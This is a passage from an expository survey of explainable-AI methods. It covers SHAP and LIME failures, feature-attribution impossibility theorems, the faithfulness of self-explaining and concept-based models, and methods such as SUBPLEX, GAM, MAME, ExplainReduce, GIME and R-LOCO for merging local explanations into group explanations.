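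| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the case with X1 = 1 and X2 = 1, X1 alone guarantees an output of 1, and X2 makes no difference. But revealing X1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while revealing it after X2 lowers it from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel, so X1 gets a score of 0 and X2 gets 0.25. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, there is a function and a case for which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. The proof does not show how often this happens with trained models.

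Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the expected output with a function based on which sets of features guarantee the prediction. A simple example is a function that equals 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. With this function, X1 gets 1 and X2 gets 0 in their example. For the loan applicant, X1, X2 and X6 each get 1/3, and the inactive features get 0. These values identify the right features but no longer show that X1 added twice as much to her score as X2 did.

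### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine a practical use of attributions: finding out how the output would respond if one feature changed. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline, which can be a single input or a distribution.
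- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then the attribution for a feature depends only on that feature's function, value and baseline.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the case. The theorem does not cover LIME, which is not complete.

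Suppose a score depends only on income, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an applicant has an income of 0.5. Model A's score equals income. Model B's score rises at the same rate until income reaches about 0.41, then falls at that rate.

| Income | −1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | −1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score from model B | −0.83 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0 |

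Both models have an average score of 0 and give this applicant 0.5, so any complete and linear method must attribute 0.5 to income under both. Yet a slightly higher income would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that there is room to vary the feature around the case, and that the baseline includes some values outside the range of interest. The second is that, for any model in the class considered, the class also contains models that behave identically near the case but follow different linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

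Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, some model has both. They do this by keeping a model unchanged near the case and changing it elsewhere until the average prediction has the required value. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore have the same attribution, as models A and B do.

Now consider any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". Its specificity is the lowest probability of recognising the first behaviour, over all models that have it. Its sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second. Since some pair of models with opposite behaviours gets the same attribution, the rule must treat them alike, and so

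specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 on both, which is as good as any such rule can guarantee.

The theorem's guarantee concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that SHAP gives the wrong direction half of the time for models that people actually train. SHAP meets both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem shows how little a user can infer from the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites it for a different claim, that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

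Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases by averaging over a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, in which a follows a standard normal distribution. For a case at x = 1 and a baseline where xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign for 25 to 50 per cent of the models.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied individual features by up to 10 per cent of their range and recorded how the output changed. They checked whether attributions predicted which direction of change raised the output and whether a feature mattered at all. According to their charts, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. They ran LIME with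 samples drawn tightly around each case, not with its default bins, so this result doesn't show that the default version works.

They advise defining the question first and then testing it directly on the model. A bank that wants to know whether a longer credit history would help an applicant can run the classifier again with nine months of history, then ten, and so on. The gradient is enough for very small changes, but it would not show the switch at X6 = 0 in the two-regime example.

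Direct testing can require many runs of the model when several features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that might form a watermark on an X-ray, and a model whose output can change no faster than its input. They ask whether changing the pixels by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. With about 20,000 runs, a test would detect such an effect at least 90 per cent of the time and never report one that does not exist. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

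### Explanations that change between runs

*Green LIME* (2025) calls disagreement between runs on the same case the most frequent criticism of LIME. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this disagreement for images by running LIME several times and averaging the rank correlation between every pair of runs. A result of 1 means that every run ranked the image regions in the same order.

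The simplest remedy is to take more samples. In the linear setting that Garreau and von Luxburg studied, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many runs of the black box. Sokol and colleagues note that when sampling is random, only fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, guarantees the same explanation each time. But this hides the variation without removing it, since a different seed might have produced a different explanation.

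Other repairs change the sampling. *Green LIME* uses a statistical design to choose the samples, and DLIME, described in the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), replaces random perturbation with clustering. *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and USLIME as other variants with improved sampling. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) instead replaces the linear formula, a change that addresses poor fit more than randomness.

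Instability is more serious in some settings than in others. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* repeated each explanation ten times and found LIME very consistent for fault detection. When a neural network predicted energy use, the explanations varied more for cases near the boundary between building types.

The explanations would be unfaithful even without the randomness. The coefficients of 0.17 for the active features and 0.48 for the inactive ones are the values for a very large number of samples, so every run would produce the same misleading ranking.

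### Explanations that change between similar cases

Differences between runs on one case are always noise, but differences between similar cases may reflect a real change in the model, as they do on either side of X6 = 0 in the two-regime example. Across that boundary, the Shapley values change from weights of (3/4, 3/4, 1/4, 1/4) to (1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4), only half as much as the faithful coefficients. A test that rewarded stability would therefore score them higher than the faithful explanation. It would be more informative to check whether the model's behaviour changed between the two cases before attributing the difference to a fault in the explanation.

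Retraining the model can also change an explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature against every other. In the bank's records, one trained classifier might rely on missed payments and another on collectors' files, yet both could make the same predictions for every past applicant. A faithful ranking would put a different feature first for each classifier. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many trained models, which gives strongly correlated features similar scores but no longer ranks them against each other. The averages may be useful for learning about the data, but a rejected applicant needs to know which of the two features her bank's classifier used.

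## Whether built-in explanations are faithful

If a bank uses a self-explaining model, the model computes a rejected applicant's score from the numbers in her explanation, so she does not need to check whether a surrogate imitated the model correctly. If the explanation includes a concept labelled "steady employment", with a value of 0.8 and a coefficient of 0.5, she can be certain that the model added 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to her score.

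She will probably also conclude that the bank considers her employment steady, and that steadier employment would raise her score. Neither conclusion follows from the arithmetic, because the 0.8 may measure something other than steady employment, and the coefficient may not describe what would happen if the value rose. The design of self-explaining models guarantees that they use these numbers, so most criticism of them is about what the numbers mean.

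### Many explanations for one prediction

As the two-regime example showed, SENN's formula alone does not determine the explanation. Suppose a SENN has two concepts, with values of 1 and 2, and its output is 5. Two different pairs of coefficients give this output:

(3 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 5

(1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 5

With the coefficients (3, 1), the first concept contributes more than the second. With (1, 2), the second contributes four times as much as the first.

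In general, adding a vector v to the coefficients θ leaves the prediction unchanged whenever v is orthogonal to the concept values h, meaning that v · h = 0:

(θ + v) · h = θ · h + v · h = θ · h

Here v is (−2, 1), and any multiple of it also works. With ten concepts, there are nine independent directions in which the coefficients can change without affecting the prediction. SENN computes new coefficients for every case, so they can change in these ways independently in each case.

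Some people explain a language model's predictions with its attention weights, which determine how much each piece of the input counts in one step of the computation. But *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that different weights can produce the same output when the input is long enough. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes removing the part of the weights that does not affect the output, which leaves a unique set of weights.

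The same remedy would make SENN's coefficients unique but useless. Removing the part of (3, 1) that is orthogonal to the concept values (1, 2) leaves (1, 2), and the same is true of any other coefficients that give an output of 5. The result is always proportional to the concept values, so it adds no information beyond those values and the output. Attention weights retain more information because they must reproduce a whole list of numbers instead of one.

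### How far the stability penalty helps

When the concepts can vary independently, SENN's training penalty largely removes this freedom, because the penalty is then zero only if the coefficients equal the model's slopes.

The penalty can't separate concepts that always move together. Suppose the concept values are always t and 2t, and the output is 5t. If t rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.5. The coefficients (3, 1) account for this as 0.3 + 0.2, and (1, 2) as 0.1 + 0.4. Both pairs have a penalty of zero, and both are perfectly stable because they never change. SENN favors concepts that are mostly inactive, but such concepts can still move together.

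Interactions cause a different problem, even when the concepts are independent. Suppose the output is the product of two features with values 1 and 2. The output is 2, and its slopes are 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second. If SENN used these slopes as coefficients, its output would be (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 4 instead of 2. The coefficients closest to the slopes that still give 2 are 1.6 and 0.2. A user would conclude from the 0.2 that raising the second feature has almost no effect, but the true slope is five times as large. The penalty makes such errors smaller but cannot remove them, because no coefficients can both equal the slopes and give the correct output.

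*LiD-GLM* (Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a model that adds a neural network's correction to a linear formula. The correction can cancel what the formula appears to show. If the formula gives income a coefficient of 2 and the correction subtracts 1.5 for each unit of income, the real effect is only 0.5. Splittgerber and colleagues limit how fast the correction can change and start training from an ordinary linear model. After training, they move the part of the correction that is linear in the features into the coefficients, so the coefficient for income in this example would fall to 0.5. As in any linear regression, the result is unique only if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

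### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

The concept values can also change while the coefficients and the output stay the same. With coefficients (3, 1), for example, the concept values (1, 2) and (2, −1) both give an output of 5. Someone who can alter the input slightly might therefore change the concepts in an explanation without changing the prediction.

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) tested a self-explaining neural network that recognised handwritten digits with 12 concepts. They searched for small changes to an image of a 9 that would bring its concept values close to those of a 2, while the network still classified it as a 9. They found such changes, and the coefficients hardly moved. Across the test images, an altered image's concept values were generally closer to those of some other digit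 than an unaltered image's values were to those of the nearest image of the same digit.

SENN's stability condition does not prevent this. It limits how much the coefficients can change relative to the change in the concept values, so a large jump in the concept values loosens the limit. The stability measure in the 2018 experiments has the same weakness, so unstable concepts improve a model's score.

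Zheng and colleagues also attacked a network that classifies digits by their distance from 15 prototypes. The network's coefficients are the same for every image, so it is perfectly stable by SENN's measure. Before the attack, the prototype closest to one image of a 2 was another 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the closest was a 0, at a distance of 0.94. The network still classified the image as a 2, so someone reading the explanation would conclude that it did so because the image resembles a 0.

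Concept bottleneck models are also vulnerable to attack. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) give the example of an attacker who makes the model report severe bone spurs on a knee x-ray without changing the overall arthritis grade. A doctor who trusted that report might prescribe expensive drugs or surgery for a problem that does not exist.

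They tested the attacks on models for digits, birds and knee x-rays, using up to 500 test images for each and skipping images the model already got wrong. One kind of attack tried to erase a concept the model had found in the image. The table gives the share of targeted concepts it erased without changing the prediction.

| How the researchers trained the model | Digits | Birds | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
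| Concepts and prediction together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts first, then the prediction | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Concepts first, then both together | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Concepts first, then both, with the defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Another kind of attack added false concepts. On the bird model trained in one stage, the attack added about a third as many concepts as were originally present, and 92 per cent of the original concepts remained.

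At each training step, the defence changes an image slightly to make the model's concept scores as wrong as possible, then trains the model to give the correct scores anyway. This made concepts much harder to erase but predictions less accurate. The model misidentified 28 per cent of birds, compared with 21 per cent after the same two-stage training without the defence. Sinha and colleagues did not test the defence on SENN.

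An attacker has to search for these changes, so the success rates do not measure how often ordinary images produce misleading concepts. When the researchers altered images without targeting the concepts, they erased at most 4 per cent of them, although they still introduced many false ones in the digit images. In all these attacks, the model used the concept values it displayed, but the values no longer matched their labels.

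### Concept scores that carry extra information

That connection can also fail when nobody attacks the model. Sinha and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) on "information leakage", in which a concept score carries more information than its label suggests.

Suppose the first part of a bank's model scores steady employment from 0 to 1. Among applicants with steady jobs, it gives 0.91 to those with a debt collector's file and 0.93 to those without one. If the second part of the model approves applicants who score above 0.92, the collector's file decides the outcome. Yet every applicant's explanation lists steady employment and doesn't mention debt. Rounding each score to yes or no would remove this hidden information about debt, but it would also discard real differences in how steady people's employment is.

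Training both parts of a model together encourages leakage, because any extra information in the concept scores can improve the predictions. Sinha and colleagues' results with bird models are consistent with this. As in the experiments of Koh and colleagues, the model trained in one stage was better at naming birds than the model that learned the concepts first. But it got 13 per cent of the concepts wrong, compared with 7 per cent for the other model. This does not prove that information leaked, because the concept scores might differ for other reasons.

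Margeloiu and colleagues computed heat maps of the pixels that influenced the score for a single concept and found that the maps did not match where that concept was in the image. A score for wing colour, for example, might depend on pixels outside the wing.

In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues raised a related problem with prototype models. The network compares images using lists of internal numbers, and two images with similar numbers can look different to a person. The altered 2 that was closest to a 0 is an extreme case. Even when the match is sensible, the user may see the wrong part of the image, because many prototype models show a rectangular crop or an enlarged, low-resolution heat map that only approximates the area the network used.

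In 2025, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues still cited these criticisms of concept bottlenecks and prototypes as reasons for a new design. They point out that the part of the network that computes the concepts remains a black box in both kinds of model.

### Comparing explanations with random ones

One way to test a built-in explanation is to check whether it does better than a random one. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each network explains a prediction by marking part of the graph as relevant, and the paper compares that part with a random part of the same size.

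They fed each network only the relevant part of the graph, which should leave the prediction unchanged, and then only the rest, which should change it. They used two sets of real molecules and two sets of artificial graphs whose classes depended on known shapes. One of the four networks failed to learn the artificial tasks, so they tested it only on the molecules, which left 14 combinations of network and dataset.

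In 11 of the 14, the network's own explanation preserved the prediction more often than a random part did. But in only seven, removing the explanation changed the prediction more often than removing a random part did. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between the five runs of each experiment.

The clearest failure came from a network that classified every graph in one artificial dataset correctly. The class depended only on whether the graph contained a house shape or a ring of five points, so a good explanation would have marked that shape. Keeping only the part of each graph that the network marked as its explanation changed 59 per cent of its predictions, and removing that part changed 1 per cent. Keeping only random parts changed 50 per cent, as did removing random parts. The network evidently relied on something outside its own explanation.

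A perfect-looking score may also mean little. Christiansen and colleagues used a third measure, which compares the predicted probabilities for the relevant part with those for the whole graph. On one set of molecules, a network got the best possible score, 0.00, but so did random parts.

The researchers call these results preliminary. A fragment of a graph can also be unlike anything in the network's training data, so a prediction may change for that reason and not because something important is missing. Comparing the fragment with a random one only partly controls for this.

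Christiansen and colleagues suggest that explanations from prototype-based networks may be faithful to the prototypes but not to the graph. The network computes its prediction from the graph's similarity to the prototypes, but it needs a second, inexact step to show the user which atoms or links produced that similarity.

### Tracing concepts through the whole network

FaCT, the image classifier described earlier, is designed to make that second step exact. It uses B-cos layers, which have no constant terms and multiply their input by weights that depend on the input. Several of these layers in a row are equivalent to a single multiplication, so each output is exactly the sum of the inputs' contributions.

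Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder partway through the network. At each position in the image, it rewrites the network's internal numbers as a combination of concepts, usually no more than 32 of the thousands available. The later layers receive only what can be rebuilt from these concepts, so no information can bypass the concepts. A class's score is a sum of contributions from concepts, and each concept's activation is a sum of contributions from pixels.

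To test FaCT's contributions, the researchers deleted concepts from 400 images in order of importance. The score fell faster when they ranked concepts by these contributions than by two common approximations. Some of the sharpest falls came from a few concepts active in every image. The researchers think these may represent an average of the network's internal numbers, which would mean little to a user. FaCT's ranking still did better when they left those concepts in place.

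Exact contributions do not necessarily show what would happen if a concept changed. A simple B-cos unit multiplies a weighted sum of its inputs by the cosine of the angle between the inputs and the weights. If the inputs are 3 and 4 and the weights are 1 and 0, the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 1.8. The first input contributes all of this and the second contributes nothing. But if the second input rises from 4 to 5, the cosine falls and the output drops to about 1.54. An input with no contribution can therefore affect the output even though the contributions add up correctly, as X6 does in the two-regime example.

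The concepts also have to mean something to people. The researchers measure consistency, which is whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing in different images. For each image, they look at how DINOv2, a separate image network, represents the pixels that activated the concept. The concept's score is based on how similar these representations are across images, minus the score a random concept would get. On one network, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.09 for the internal features of an ordinary B-cos network. Because the measure depends on DINOv2, it could differ from people's judgments of similarity, as prototypes can. But its ranking of the concepts correlated positively with the ratings of all 38 volunteers in the user study, and strongly for 20 of them.

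For each concept, the volunteers looked at the ten images that activated it most and rated how interpretable it was from 1 to 5. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the rating by about half a point on average for concepts from early layers. The volunteers did not have to say what a concept meant, so the study does not show whether they would have agreed on its meaning. The researchers also used software to name some of the concepts, and the software labeled one concept "flexible" that the researchers described as limbs.

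Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation may be uninterpretable, and that some of FaCT's concepts got low ratings. The set of concepts depends partly on the training settings. When they changed the number of concepts that could be active at once, the resulting sets scored 0.76 for similarity in an early layer and 0.70 in a late one, where identical sets would score 1. Two versions of FaCT could therefore explain the same photograph with somewhat different concepts, even if each explanation were faithful to its own version.

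FaCT was less accurate than B-cos networks, by under 3 per cent on ImageNet and, in the later layers, by under 1 per cent on the bird photographs.

### Models that people can read as a whole

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by using a model that people can read in full. Her rule list for re-arrest uses age, sex and the number of prior offences, which come from court records rather than a neural network. Anyone can reapply the rules to see how the prediction would change if a defendant were a year older.

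Fixed coefficients also remove most of SENN's freedom. Suppose a linear model gives an output of 5 when its features are 1 and 2, and an output of 3 when they are 1 and 0. The coefficients (3, 1) fit both cases, but (1, 2) fit only the first, since they give 1 in the second. SENN could use (1, 2) in the first case and (3, 1) in the second, as long as the cases are far enough apart for the coefficients to change gradually between them.

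When two features always agree in the data, as missed payments and collectors' files did in the earlier example, a bank cannot tell from the data which one it should use. But if the bank publishes a linear formula, anyone can see which one it does use, and an applicant for whom the two differ will get the decision the formula gives. With a SENN whose second concept is always twice the first, no applicant can depart from that ratio, so nothing could show which coefficients were right.

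This argument depends on the inputs as well as the formula. As Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recognise, people can interpret a linear model partly because its features are measured. The digit network that Zheng and colleagues attacked also has fixed coefficients, and a user could read its final formula in full. The attack still succeeded because the formula's inputs were distances computed by a neural network, and a person can't check those distances by looking at the image.

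## Whether individual explanations can be combined into group explanations

In the two-regime example, an analyst with the exact slopes for every applicant could sort the applicants into two groups and find that X6 separates them. Individual explanations can therefore be combined into a correct group explanation if they are exact. LIME and SHAP rarely return exact slopes, so their explanations vary from case to case and the analyst has to decide which are similar enough to group. A wrong explanation or a poor measure of similarity can put an applicant in the wrong group.

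### Clustering lists of attributions

SUBPLEX, the tool that Chan and colleagues built, works in five steps:

1. The analyst computes an attribution for every case, with one number per feature. Any local method will do.
2. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the columns of numbers with a few weighted combinations that preserve as much of the variation between cases as possible.
3. K-means clustering divides the cases into k groups. It assigns each case to the nearest group average, recalculates the averages and repeats.
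4. For each group, a bar chart shows the average attribution of every feature, and overlaid histograms show how much the attributions vary.
5. The analyst selects cases on a two-dimensional map and makes them a new group, or merges groups that look alike.

The map exaggerates the gaps between groups, so an analyst could see a clear gap between two groups that barely differ. To make clusters easier to see, the software shrinks the distances between reference points in the same cluster by 30 per cent and pulls the other cases towards the reference points of their own cluster.

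In a demonstration with 6,600 credit applicants, an expert first removed a cluster in which no feature had a high attribution, then found five patterns among the rest. Recent inquiries and overdue accounts counted most in one group, and the average age of the applicant's accounts counted most in another. But the applicants he removed are also a group, and a regulator may care most about them because nobody can explain the decisions they received.

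When the expert replaced the most useful features with random numbers and retrained the model, about two-thirds of the applicants fell into a cluster without high attributions. He concluded that the model had no consistent basis for its decisions about them, but the explanation method may have missed one.

### Why the synthetic test proves little

Chan and colleagues tested the clustering step on 10,000 artificial cases with two features and two classes. Feature A determines the class in the first half of the data, and feature B in the second.

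| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| First half, class 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| First half, class 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Second half, class 1 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Second half, class 2 | 2 to 3 | 4 to 5 |

They trained a random forest, which classified 99.95 per cent of the test cases correctly, and explained its predictions with LIME. As expected, A tended to have the higher attributions in the first half and B in the second. They then added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random numbers to the attributions and checked whether k-means could still recover the two halves. Their charts show that accuracy fell sharply without PCA but much less with it. PCA also made the clustering faster.

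But an analyst could find these groups from the raw data without explanations, because B is at most 2 in the first half and at least 3 in the second. A harder test would use groups that overlap in most features and differ only in how the model treats them. The researchers also set k-means to find two groups, but an analyst with real data would not know the number of groups.

The noise was also unusually harmless. Random numbers in thousands of unrelated columns form no strong pattern, while the difference between the two halves is concentrated in A and B, so PCA can keep the difference and discard most of the noise. The errors of LIME and SHAP in the two-regime example, however, are systematic. If LIME gives high attributions to the same inactive features in many similar cases, those errors form a pattern that PCA will preserve.

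### Clustering rankings of features

*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* uses nearly the same artificial data to test global attribution mapping, or GAM. GAM drops the signs of the attributions and divides each one by the total for its case, which gives every feature a share of the importance. It then picks K cases, called medoids, that minimise the sum over all cases of

(distance from the case's attribution to that of the nearest medoid)

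Each medoid's attribution becomes the explanation for its group. One of the two distances that the paper offers is

d(π, σ) = Σᵢ π_w(i) · σ_w(i) · (π(i) − σ(i))²

Here π and σ are two attributions, π_w(i) is feature i's share in π, and π(i) is its rank there. A difference in rank counts more when the feature has a large share in both attributions.

On 2,000 test cases, GAM with LIME found groups of 953 and 1,047, close to the true split of 1,000 each. A accounted for 93 per cent of the importance in the first group's explanation, and B for 95 per cent in the second's. When A determined the class in 75 per cent of cases, the groups contained 72 and 28 per cent of the cases.

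The result depended on the local method. With Integrated Gradients instead of LIME, the evenly split data produced groups of 610 and 1,390. With DeepLIFT, another method for neural networks, the groups and their explanations varied greatly with the choice of baseline. Someone who did not know how the data was made could not have told which method gave the correct group sizes.

GAM's distance also has a flaw that data with only two features can't reveal. Consider three applicants in the two-regime example, with attributions that correctly ignore the inactive features:

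| Applicant | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, first regime | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, first regime | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| R, second regime | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

P and Q rank X1 and X2 in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. P and R have no feature in common, so every product of their shares is zero, which makes the distance between them zero. GAM is therefore more likely to group P with R than with Q, even though the model scores R by a different formula. The paper's other distance multiplies the shares in the same way and has the same flaw. The flaw is worst for explanations with many zeros, which are the easiest to read.

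On real data, GAM's groups were not very different from one another. When GAM grouped DeepLIFT attributions for a neural network that identifies poisonous mushrooms, all three groups shared an average of eight of their ten most important features.

### Merging explanations without losing fidelity

SUBPLEX and GAM compare attributions only with other attributions and never check whether a group's explanation still matches the model. A local linear formula allows this check because its prediction for any case can be compared with the model's output.

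Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, build the check into the merging. Their method, MAME, fits formulas to all cases at once by minimising

Σᵢ [ Σ_z ψ(xᵢ, z) · (f(z) − g(z)·θᵢ)² + αᵢ‖θᵢ‖₁ ] + β Σ_{i<j} w_ij ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂

θᵢ is the list of coefficients for case i, g(z) is the list of features of a perturbed version z, and ψ is a proximity weight. The first term is the same weighted error that LIME minimises, and the α term keeps each formula short. The last term penalises differences between the formulas of linked cases, and w_ij sets the strength of each link.

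When β is zero, every case keeps its own LIME explanation. As β rises, the formulas move closer together and eventually merge. Suppose the best income coefficient is 1 for one applicant and 3 for another, and the penalty for moving either coefficient by t is t². If the link between the applicants has strength 1, the coefficients become 1 + β/2 and 3 − β/2, so they meet at 2 when β reaches 2. Recording the order of the merges gives a tree, with single cases at the bottom, one explanation for the whole dataset at the top and groups in between. MAME then refits the formula for every group to the model's outputs.

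The most useful comparison is with Two Step, which clusters finished LIME explanations and takes the median of each group. Ramamurthy and colleagues measured the error of each method's formulas in predicting how the black box's output changed between a fixed baseline and a new case. They used five datasets, with a random forest and a neural network for each. MAME's error was on average 2 per cent lower than Two Step's for the random forests and 8 per cent lower for the neural networks, so checking fidelity during the merging helped only slightly on this measure. Compared with SP-LIME, which selects representative cases, MAME's error was 11 per cent lower for the random forests and 34 per cent lower for the neural networks. These figures are averages over all levels of the tree, so they don't show how the methods compare when a user wants only four or five groups.

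MAME merges cases only along links, so the choice of links limits which groups it can form. In these experiments, the researchers sorted the cases by the black box's prediction and linked each case only to its neighbours in the list. Each group therefore covers an unbroken range of predictions. In the two-regime example, both formulas produce the same range of scores, so every such group would mix the two regimes, even with perfect local explanations. Linking cases with similar features might avoid this, but the researchers did not try it.

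An analyst can also use outside knowledge to link cases. In a study of pump failures in oil wells, an expert knew of four groups of manufacturers, and the researchers linked the cases accordingly. The expert found that MAME's four groups matched the manufacturers, whereas Two Step's were mixed. This shows that MAME can preserve groups that are already known, which is easier than discovering them.

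### Keeping a few of the formulas

Merging may be unnecessary if many local explanations are nearly interchangeable. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, start with a large set of local formulas and keep only k of them. They first calculate how far each formula's output is from the black box's output on every case. They then choose the set S that maximises one of three quantities:

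- coverage, C(S), the share of cases for which at least one formula in S has an error of at most ε;
- the reduction in average error, when each case uses whichever formula in S suits it best;
- a balance of the two, λ·C(S) + (1 − λ)·(L₀ − L(S))/L₀, where L(S) is the average error and L₀ is its starting value.

ExplainReduce selects the formulas with a greedy algorithm, which has the same 63 per cent guarantee as in SP-LIME. SP-LIME selects explanations to cover important features, whereas ExplainReduce selects them to cover cases, which is closer to the purpose of a group explanation.

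In experiments on 12 datasets, five formulas often did as well as 500 local explanations on new cases, and on some datasets slightly better. In one artificial dataset, the output followed a different linear formula in each of four clusters. ExplainReduce recovered formulas close to the true ones and matched most test cases to the right formula.

In the two-regime example, the formulas X1 + X2 and X3 + X4 would be enough. But a formula can cover a case without containing the features that the model used for it. With a tolerance of 0.1, X1 + X2 also covers about 7 per cent of the cases in the second regime, because the two sums happen to be close in those cases. If an analyst kept only X1 + X2, these applicants would get an explanation with high fidelity but the wrong features.

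Another difficulty is deciding which formula to use for a new case. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the formula of the most similar case in the training data. On the Adult dataset, a single linear formula for everybody matched the neural network better on new cases than the full set of local explanations did, although the single formula was within tolerance for only about 60 per cent of cases. This is probably because similar people in this dataset often need different formulas, so copying a neighbour's formula can cause large errors.

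Gao, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, object to choosing a new case's formula by checking which one matches the black box best. To do that, a user must already have the output that the formula was supposed to predict. Their method, GIME, therefore learns K formulas together with a description of the cases to which each applies. It gives case x a score for every group k,

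h_k(x) = τ · φ_k · x/‖x‖

and turns the scores into probabilities. φ_k is a list of weights that shows which features define the group, and τ sets how sharp the borders are. Training alternates between improving the formulas and improving the borders, so that both reduce the same error.

The table shows the typical error in predicting a black box's output on new cases from three datasets. For LIME, the researchers used a selection of representative explanations.

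| Dataset | LIME | MAME | GIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 0.415 | 0.212 | 0.127 |
| Wine Quality | 0.372 | 0.356 | 0.236 |
| Communities | 0.532 | 0.493 | 0.240 |

GIME's errors were also 15 to 19 per cent lower than those of the best alternative in the comparison. Gao and colleagues were testing their own method, but the size of its lead over LIME suggests that an analyst loses much by explaining single cases first and only later asking where each explanation applies. However, GIME's border between two groups always passes through the point where every feature is zero, so it can express a switch at X6 = 0 but not at X6 = 0.3, unless the analyst shifts the data first.

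### Clustering on the cost of leaving a feature out

None of these comparisons measures whether the groups lead to the right features. Amoukou and Brunel tested this directly on artificial models. Because they distrust LIME and SHAP as starting points, they built their own method, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), on a different measure for each case. It has five steps:

1. Train one model, f₀, to predict the output from all the features, and another, f₋ⱼ, for each feature j, to predict it from the rest.
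2. For every case, calculate how much the error grows without feature j.
3. Cluster the cases by these increases.
4. Average the increases within each cluster, and use the averages as the explanation of every case in it.
5. Assign a new case to the cluster whose members are closest to it in the original features.

For a numerical output y with variance σ², the increase is

Δⱼ = [ (y − f₋ⱼ(x))² − (y − f₀(x))² ] / σ²

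The applicant from the earlier discussion of LIME and SHAP had X1 = 0.2, X2 = 0.1, X3 = 0.9, X4 = 0.8 and X6 = −0.3, and her score was 0.3. If the trained models are exact, and leaving out the division by σ², her increases are:

| Feature left out | Prediction without it | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| X2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| X3, X4 or X5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| X6 | 1.0 | 0.49 |

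R-LOCO gives X3 and X4 scores of zero, whereas SHAP gave them 0.225 and 0.2. R-LOCO leaves out one feature at a time, so when X3 is left out, X6 is still included and shows that X3 is irrelevant.

The increases in the first regime average 1/3 each for X1, X2 and X6, and zero for the other features. In the second regime, X3 and X4 replace X1 and X2. A boundary midway between these two sets of averages puts every case in the right group. However, averaging loses individual detail. Leaving out X1 raised this applicant's error four times as much as leaving out X2, but her group's explanation gives the two features equal importance.

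Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one regime, the other regime's coefficients do not affect its averages. The proof covers only features that play no part in defining the regimes. It therefore does not cover X6, and the 0.49 in the table comes largely from X3 and X4. If a cluster includes cases from the wrong regime, the error is proportional to their share. With one such case in ten, the average for X1 would fall from 0.33 to 0.30 and the average for X3 would rise from 0 to 0.03.

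### Results on artificial models

Amoukou and Brunel compared R-LOCO with SHAP, LIME and LOCO, which uses the same increases but averages them over all cases. They used three models with known answers:

- the two-regime model;
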